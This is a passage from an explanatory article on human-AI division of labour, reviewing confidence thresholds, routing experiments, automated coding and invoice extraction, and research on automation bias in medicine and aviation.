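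Those mistakes were common. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports a test on 1,000 cases. Three experts independently recoded each case, and the national office settled any disagreements. The original manual process, including its later checks, had given the right event code in 52.4% of cases, compared with 69.8% for a neural network working alone. For the part of the body, the figures were 84.4% and 91.9%. Across all six codes, the network made 39% fewer errors on average. If people get about 48% of event codes wrong, then under the formula the program should act whenever it is more than 52% likely to be right, even if reviews cost nothing.

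Some of the errors on both sides came from ambiguous text. A worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and the classification has no code that covers both. The experts agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time on average, so sending such a case to a person doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded the program's role slowly and, according to a talk it gave, used the program only for review at first. Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the program on them. This matters more as coverage grows, because a program that assigns 93% of event codes also handles most of the difficult ones. The yearly table gives no error rates, and the 2017 test can't supply them because it used an earlier type of network.

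High coverage is easier to justify here than in a pharmacy, because a single wrong code hardly affects a national statistic. Errors that the program repeats are more dangerous, such as always assigning an unusual injury to a more common category. Hundreds of these would distort the estimates, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines rules and confidence scores in its survey of household spending. A dictionary matches about half of the diary entries directly, and a machine-learning model handles others. The bureau estimates that 10–20% of the model's predictions will have low confidence and need human review.

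A threshold can't help when a system fails to produce a reading. *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records* tested a medical coding program on synthetic reports that should have had 500 codes. The program got 73.6% right and 17% wrong, gave inaccurate codes for 5.2%, and missed 4.2%. The 21 missed codes had no score to compare with a threshold, so someone would have to read the reports to find them.

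### Invoices and other business documents

Published automation rates for business documents may not measure coverage in the sense used here. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that had processed 955 real documents by January 2026, with an "automation rate" of 97.0%. This is the share that stayed within the AI system instead of going to older software or a manual web portal. It includes documents that went to a reviewer because they failed a check or scored below the threshold, typically 80–90%.

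The labour savings don't show the coverage either. Gosmar, who is head of AI at the company Tesisquare, and Zenezini estimate that an office with 100,000 invoices a year could save about 70% of its staff time. Reviewing an invoice takes about 45 seconds and processing one by hand takes 120, so an office would save 62.5% even if it reviewed every invoice.

The accuracy figures come from 100 of the documents. A language model that read the PDFs directly got every required field right in 60% of them. Sorting and splitting the documents and converting them to structured text raised this to 90%. Adding automatic checks raised it to 92.5%, and adding human review raised it to 98.5%. People corrected about four fifths of the documents that the software had left with errors. But an error rate of 1.5% in 100 documents is only one or two documents, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 4%.

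Most of the automatic checks are sensible, such as requiring the net amount and tax to add up to the total. But when a check passes, the system raises its confidence in the fields involved to near certainty, which is risky if the check is weak. An invoice dated 1 May with a due date of 05/06/2026 passes the check that the due date is after the invoice date, whether the supplier meant 6 May or 5 June. The system could then treat an ambiguous date as almost certain and never show it to anyone.

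Some published figures fail a simple arithmetic test. Dividing a model's overall accuracy by the share of readings accepted gives the highest possible accuracy among the accepted readings, and buyers can check any supplier's figures this way. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy with 80% of the invoice fields accepted, but the model had read only 73.3% of all the fields correctly, so the accuracy could have been at most 91.6%. By Kotte's formula, even a perfect confidence score could have accepted at most 74% of the fields at 99.1% accuracy.

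Confidence scores can also be too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), software read financial statements with an average confidence of 0.781, yet the auditors' review put its accuracy at 100%. An office that sent every value scoring below 0.8 to staff for review would probably have paid them to confirm many correct values.

Agreement between programs gave a clearer signal in *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026), which combined two OCR programs with two ways of extracting fields. When all four combinations agreed on a value, it was right 98.7% of the time. When three agreed, their value was right only 55.9% of the time, and when they split two against two, the value chosen by fixed rules was right only 43.0% of the time. The system still accepted values from both kinds of disagreement, and processed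 56.4% of 450 images without a person, with 95.5% of their fields correct. These disagreements involved only 206 of the 7,650 fields, so sending them all to a person would have added little work, and about half of the checks would have found an error.

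## Is it better to divide the cases or to have a person check every one?

Amazon kept a technician and a pharmacist on every prescription, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics let its program code most injury reports on its own. Their tasks differed too much for the results to show which arrangement is better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) compared several arrangements on one task, fact-checking. Dividing the cases worked best, because people who saw every case too often overruled the AI when it was confident and right. Whether the same is true for prescriptions or invoices depends on how often the staff handling them would make the same mistake.

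### What people do with the AI's answer

The participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, working without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated this probability against known answers. Participants saw the probability and could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance of winning $20 more.

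The central quantity in the paper is V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. If x is 0.81 and the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true and is right 81% of the time. If x is 0.24, it calls the statement false and is right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, and it should decide alone when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

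This is the earlier formula for acting on a reading, with the review cost r set to zero and the reviewer's error rate h equal to 1 − V(x). Unlike before, h depends on the probability the reviewer sees.

The first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, estimated V(x) from 45,030 judgements by 1,501 people:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides after seeing it |
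|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI. Between those points, they did better than the AI. These differences nearly cancelled out over all the statements, where people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so the averages alone don't show that it matters who decides.

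People who used the AI's answer perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy it whenever they had nothing better to go on. Automating the confident statements can therefore improve accuracy only because people make mistakes in using the answer. These participants mostly trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1.

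Exaggerating the AI's confidence would probably not solve the problem for long. The researchers calculated that it could raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the exaggerated figures. Once people learned to correct for the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below their accuracy with unexaggerated probabilities.

### The arrangements compared

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, each of whom was assigned eight statements under each one. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw:

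| Arrangement | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
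| People decide everything without help | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI scored 2.6 points higher than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. Full automation would have scored 73.3%, about 1.6 points lower than dividing the cases but a point higher than people with the AI's help.

Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements produced a gain of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It also took a quarter more human time, partly because people decided somewhat more of the statements. On these results, an office has little reason to show the probability.

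More complex ways of combining the two probably wouldn't help much either. The researchers built a statistical model that used both the AI's probability and each person's own assessment, and it reached 75.3%. An office that must have a person decide every case could show the AI's confidence as one of three levels, which worked as well as an exact probability.

The experiment is a limited guide to document work. The participants were lay people, and calling a true statement false counted the same as calling a false one true. The AI's probabilities were calibrated on about 42,000 statements with known answers, far more than most offices have. The statements were ordinary encyclopedia facts, which GPT-4o may have partly memorised.

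Perhaps the most important difference is that a fact-checker has to find the answer, while a clerk checking an invoice total has it on the page. A careful clerk should rarely change a correct total to a wrong one. V(x) could then be higher than the AI's accuracy even for confident readings, and checking everything would be more accurate than dividing the cases, though perhaps not worth the clerk's time. Coding injury reports is more like fact-checking, since people got nearly half of the event codes wrong.

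### What changes with a better model

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. Sol was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but their reviews would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over Sol alone. In a batch of 1,000 statements, people would decide 139 and get about four more right than Sol would have. They would avoid about one error for every 35 reviews, so the reviews are worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters more than saving the work of 35 reviews.

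If people decided every case with Sol's help, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, which means 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than Sol would make alone. When a model is more accurate, an overconfident reviewer has more correct answers to overrule.

This calculation combines Sol's probabilities with the V(x) measured in 2024, without any new participants. It therefore assumes that people who see 0.5 from Sol would do as well as those who saw 0.5 from GPT-4o. The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements in the second stage to within 1.6 points, but those arrangements all used GPT-4o.

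The assumption probably overestimates how well people would do on the uncertain statements. In 2024 people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which must account for some of their advantage. If Sol is still unsure after searching, a person with the same search engine may not do much better. On the confident statements, people might overrule Sol less often once they learned how good it was, which would make checking everything less harmful than the calculation suggests.

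The official answers are also unreliable at this level of accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they found the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%, which leaves people even fewer errors to correct.

People may still add something in other settings, where they have information the system lacks. Sol and the participants had access to much the same information, but a pharmacist can phone the prescriber, and a clerk may know that a supplier has just changed its bank.

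### Do professionals do better?

An earlier experiment suggests that expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of them. (Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

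Showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower, while showing them the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but did harm when it was uncertain, which is when a system that defers would involve a person.

Uncertain predictions didn't harm the fact-checkers, but they helped them very little. Together, the two experiments give a reason to leave out the machine's best guess when it refers an ambiguous case to a person. That reason doesn't apply to listing both possible meanings of an ambiguous date, which tells the clerk about the text without favouring one answer.

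The radiologists seem to have given the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and to have treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Similarly, a clerk who reads a smudged 3 as an 8 learns very little from seeing that the model's output was also 8, because both readings came from the same smudge.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray for one common finding, airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Unlike the fact-checking study, this one didn't test the division on new cases.

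The wider literature also contains more research on people who receive advice than on divided work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A company can therefore truthfully report that AI improved its staff's work even if the AI would have done better without them.

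The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54. If people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a team that ran several tasks with the same interface:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
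| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the fact-checking results, where people helped only on the statements the AI couldn't settle.

The meta-analysis is good evidence against giving a person the final say on every case when the machine is better at the task, but very weak evidence for dividing the work. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

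Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback, and in those the combination tended to match or slightly beat the better of the person or the AI alone. The difference was clearest when people saw explanations of the AI's answers, where the combination gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it.

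No experiment in the set varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement, and still overruled the AI too often. Thirty or forty cases may be too few to learn from. An office whose staff check the same kind of document for years could do better, but it would have to tell them regularly which of their corrections were right.

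### When routing by confidence works

Two recent studies of routing show how much depends on whether people do better than the machine on the cases it defers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of 1,918 sentences from answers by the Gemini model. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

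Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

These figures are probably a little too high. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences, so one chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse. Some of the rise to 91.3% may also have come from practice, since people who had taken part earlier could return. In a comparison run at the same time, the selected passages raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a later round with a more practised group, the passages no longer helped, and showing the verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Routing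 still worked in that round, reaching 90.3%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a much wider set of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, including long-document comprehension, graduate-level science and spotting deception. GPT-5 mini answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, and people answered 49.9% correctly. The best routing method scored 69.3%, a gain far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

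People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have beaten the AI alone by only about nine points. The AI's confidence score also did not identify those questions. On the deception tests, where people came closest to the AI and in one case slightly beat it, the score was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

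The questions on which the AI had low confidence were mostly hard for people too. On 122 of the least confident ones, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. This was a harsh test because the participants were lay people and some questions were written for experts. But an office could easily make the same mistake by sending difficult prescriptions to a new technician.

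An office can find out which is better by having its usual reviewers read a sample of documents from each confidence band, all with known answers, and comparing their accuracy with the program's. If the reviewers do worse than the program even in the lowest band, a lower threshold won't fix the problem. Those cases need to go to somebody with more expertise or more information, such as the document's author. The samples must be fairly large, because with 100 readings in a band, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

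### People who see only the leftovers

These experiments lasted hours or weeks, but a well-known objection to dividing work concerns what happens over years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers who automate as much as possible leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). Removing the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, because the operator gets less practice and has less idea of what has been going on.

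Bainbridge observes that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. But this compares different operators, so it is more direct evidence that experience helps than that unused skills decline. It also concerns manual control, which is quite different from reading prescriptions. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the same problems persisted despite faster and more reliable technology, but it relied on published cases, which can't show how common the problems are.

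The objection also applies to having a person check everything. Someone who approves finished drafts all day gets little practice at reading prescriptions from scratch, and is closer to Bainbridge's operator watching the dials. A reviewer of deferred cases at least has to do the reading, but no longer sees the ordinary cases and so loses a sense of what is normal for a drug or a supplier. The loss is probably worst for newcomers, who would have to learn on the hardest documents.

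Jain and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring about this. Between the first and last rounds, people practised on sentences where the AI had low or middling confidence, but the average accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set still rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The practice seems to have carried over to ordinary sentences, although the less able people may simply have dropped out. The results don't show whether experts would keep a skill for years by practising only on sentences like these.

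One low-effort precaution is to mix some ordinary documents into the queue and have reviewers read them without seeing the machine's answer. In the worked example, with 200 deferred readings and 800 accepted ones, adding 5% of the accepted readings would put 40 ordinary cases in the queue, or one in six. The same sample can also be used to audit the accepted readings.

Reviewers also need to know how the cases left to them differ from the full set. In the fact-checking experiment, about 65% of statements were true, but only 57% of those left for people were true when the AI decided the ones it was confident about. The researchers told participants the lower figure. For a system that automated only the statements it was confident were true, the researchers predicted that people would get 65.3% of the rest right if they adjusted to the new mix and 61.2% if they didn't. An office could tell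 its clerks what share of the invoices deferred to them turn out to be misread.

### A day of hard cases

A queue with no easy cases may also be tiring. The fact-checkers showed no clear sign of this. They became faster as they went on, and in the first stage they may have become slightly more accurate after about 25 statements. But half of them finished within 44 minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how people would perform in the eighth hour of a shift.

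Hard cases take longer. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 0.5, no doubt partly because they made less effort. Suppose a hard reading takes five minutes, an easy one takes three, and 200 of every 1,000 are hard. The average is then 3.4 minutes. If an office used this average to plan for the 200 deferred readings, it would allow about 11 hours for nearly 17 hours of work, and its reviewers would have to rush the cases that most need care. The office should therefore measure r on deferred cases alone.

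### Would a person catch the silent errors?

A person who checks every reading can catch some of the silent errors, but may also miss some and introduce new ones. Suppose somebody checks all 800 accepted readings in the worked example, catches half of the eight errors, and wrongly changes 1% of the 792 correct readings. The batch then has about 12 errors instead of eight. For the confident statements in the fact-checking experiment, people also introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected.

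If the checker wrongly changes only one correct reading in 1,000, about five errors remain. The 800 reviews remove about three errors, or one for roughly every 250 reviews. Preventing a fatal dose justifies that much work, but preventing an invoice error rarely does.

An average also hides how serious each error is. A pharmacist who introduces ten harmless errors but stops one patient from taking weekly methotrexate every day has made patients safer, even though the labels are less accurate overall. The fact-checking experiment can't show this benefit because it counted every error equally. A pharmacy can still get the benefit without checking every label. It can list the drugs for which a misread direction could kill and have a person read every direction for those, regardless of the program's confidence.

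A list of dangerous drugs doesn't help when a new form or a new model makes the scores unreliable. People who see every document may notice on the first day that a supplier has changed its layout, before a monthly sample would show the change. An office can get much of this benefit by having people check everything for the first few weeks after such a change, then dividing the cases again once a fresh sample shows that the scores are reliable.

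## How readily do people accept a wrong reading from a machine?

The example at the end of the last section assumed that a checker would catch half of the eight silent errors. That may be optimistic. In several experiments on automation bias, people accepted well over half of the machine's wrong answers, even when the means to check were in front of them. But people also reject correct answers, and an office needs to know how often each mistake happens.

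A clerk who approves an invoice for 1,240.00 because the software put that figure in the total field makes an error of commission if the figure is wrong. If pharmacy software that usually warns about dangerous doses gives no warning about daily methotrexate, the pharmacist may assume the dose is safe and make an error of omission. Deferral can also lead to errors of omission, because a clerk who sees three highlighted fields on an invoice may assume the other seven are right.

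### A simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

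The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. Students gained about 11 points in total on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost about 6 in total on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving scores if it had been wrong about 20% of the time.

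These students underestimated the aid's reliability, even though people often describe automation bias as too much trust. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The more often students thought it failed, the fewer errors they made, though this may be because they had caught more of its mistakes.

### Why people go along with it

One explanation is that following a machine that is usually right saves the effort of checking. Skitka's results give this only weak support. Students with the aid reported working as hard as those without it and did no better at the joystick task, so if they saved effort on the gauges, there was no sign that they used it elsewhere.

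Another explanation is that people shift their attention from the automated task to other tasks. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, takes this idea from a 2010 review of several fields by Parasuraman and Manzey. It would explain why many researchers expected automation bias only when people do several tasks at once. But Lyell and colleagues found the bias in students who were only prescribing drugs, and interrupting them with a dose calculation made no difference. They also cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

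People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of the responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. This is discouraging for a pharmacy that relies on a technician and a pharmacist to check the same draft. However, the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to work on, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

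These explanations are compatible, and no experiment described here shows how much each contributes. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests that training or new procedures will solve the problem when some of the causes lie elsewhere. A pharmacist who overlooks a dose because the software didn't highlight it may not have intended to rely on the software.

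### Wrong advice in medicine

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched 13,821 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. Only four were similar enough to combine. In three of these, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's written interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders, so it didn't quite test how people respond to advice.

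When the computer was wrong, people made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%). People without the computer's output made the same error in 172 of 407 cases (42%), so the wrong output added about 12 errors per 100 cases. The pooled estimate is a 26% relative increase in the risk of error (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). People agreed with more than half of the wrong advice, but most of those who agreed would probably have made the same mistake by themselves.

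A cleaner measure is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Goddard found four studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, and people made this change in 6% to 11% of cases. The systems still did more good than harm in at least two of the studies. In one, doctors changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, even though doctors changed from right to wrong in 7% of cases.

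Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a task much closer to reading prescriptions. They gave 120 medical students nine written cases, each with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software either gave no alerts, correctly flagged the dangerous drug, or wrongly flagged a safe drug and missed the dangerous one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
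|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug that the software could falsely flag | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students had instructions to double-check the alerts against a standard drug reference in the software. They still missed 78% of dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were wrong, compared with 49% when there were no alerts. Experienced pharmacists would presumably miss fewer than 49% without alerts, but the increase came from the software failing to flag drugs that the students might otherwise have looked up.

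### Doctors who see wrong advice from a language model

An alert is only a line or two long, but a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent writing worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Good evidence does show, though, that people also accept errors from language models.

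*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

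Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. For the leading diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

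The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much came from lacking the good advice the other doctors had. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

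Other experiments did include people working without AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles over three experiments. Some participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided.

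In these studies the researchers controlled when the machine was wrong, but *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* looked at a model's own mistakes on real hospital admission records. When the model's answer was misleading, doctors' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and letting them read the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. But an unchanged answer may mean only that the doctor was already wrong and got no help. The doctors also rated the misleading responses lower, so they seem to have noticed problems in at least some of them.

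Medical students seem to notice when a chatbot has changed their answers but have trouble telling whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The study had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their rankings on a second look anyway.

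### People who ignore right answers

Other results seem to contradict this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who had the model therefore gained almost nothing from access to much better answers.

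Some of that gap may have come from how the doctors used the model. The researchers could give it the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while a doctor might have asked one narrow question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent studies in which doctors benefited more after training in AI or when the model was part of a collaborative workflow. The fact-checkers in the last section didn't have this problem, because they saw the AI's probability for every statement, but they still overruled it too often when it was confident.

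Both findings can be true because accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones are separate mistakes, and the same person can make both. An overall acceptance rate hides them. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 readings, 50 of which are wrong, and three clerks each accept 95% of them:

| | Readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Right readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A rejects only wrong readings | 950 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
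| Clerk B rejects readings at random | 950 | about 47 of 50 | about 47 of 950 |
| Clerk C rejects only right readings | 950 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 950 |

A manager who watches only the acceptance rate can't tell these clerks apart, although the first caught every error and the third caught none and may have added 50 more. The same problem affects Amazon Pharmacy's figure for how often technicians adopted MEDIC's suggestions. A rise in adoption is good news if the extra suggestions were right.

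Two of the experiments show how often people accepted a machine's output when it was right and when it was wrong. Lyell and colleagues' students obeyed about 92% of true alerts and 64% of false ones. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people in Shaw and Nave's study accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In both, people were somewhat better than chance at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but not nearly good enough to serve as a reliable check.

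The same two rates can look like over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose people accept 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and each of them sees 1,000 answers:

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 35 | 74% |
| 10 | 2 | 69 | 3% |

When 500 answers are wrong, the obvious problem is that people accept 400 of them. When only 10 are wrong, people still accept eight, but nearly all the answers they reject are correct, so they would do better to accept everything. Studies of automation bias tend to resemble the first row because the researchers plant many errors. Studies that use an accurate model without planting errors, like the 2024 trial, resemble the second.

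### What changes the two rates

An influence is a clear improvement only if it helps people tell right readings from wrong ones, which widens the gap between the rates at which they accept each. Other influences make people more willing to accept everything, which raises both rates. Goddard describes trust in the machine and confidence in one's own judgement as opposing forces, and found studies in which people who were surer of themselves relied less on the machine. That protects them from its errors but also makes them miss some of its right answers, as the overconfident fact-checkers did.

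Expertise seems to help people tell right readings from wrong ones. The clearest numbers come from a study of images by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
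|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, and did slightly better with right ones. But when the suggestion was wrong, even they were wrong more than half the time. Experience with the machine, unlike experience with the task, may make people less likely to resist its wrong suggestions. Goddard cites a study in which people who had become familiar with a system monitored it less well.

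*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. People may therefore check invoices better than diagnoses, since a clerk can compare an invoice total with the page in a few seconds. But an easy check helps only if people do it. Lyell and colleagues' students only had to open the drug reference to check an alert, and they still obeyed most of the false ones.

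The evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is weaker than commonly believed. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists time pressure and high workload among the conditions that make the bias more likely. Goddard planned to test the effect of time pressure on general practitioners but dropped the test because too few responded. Shaw and Nave found that people followed the chatbot's errors with or without a time limit. When the chatbot was right, it made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying. It may therefore be sensible for someone with little time to accept more of a good system's output, as long as the errors that get through aren't grave.

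Task difficulty has no consistent effect either. Lyell and colleagues gave every student some cases with three drugs to prescribe and others with eight drugs and more facts to consider, and found no difference in automation bias. Goddard cites one experiment in which people performed better on harder cases, perhaps because they looked at them more carefully.

### When errors are rare

People tend to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Goddard found several studies in which a highly reliable system made people complacent and a less reliable one kept them more alert. An office that improves its software may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but the number it misses can still fall. For example, if errors drop from 50 to 10 per 1,000 readings and the share that clerks catch drops from half to a fifth, the number missed falls from 25 to 8.

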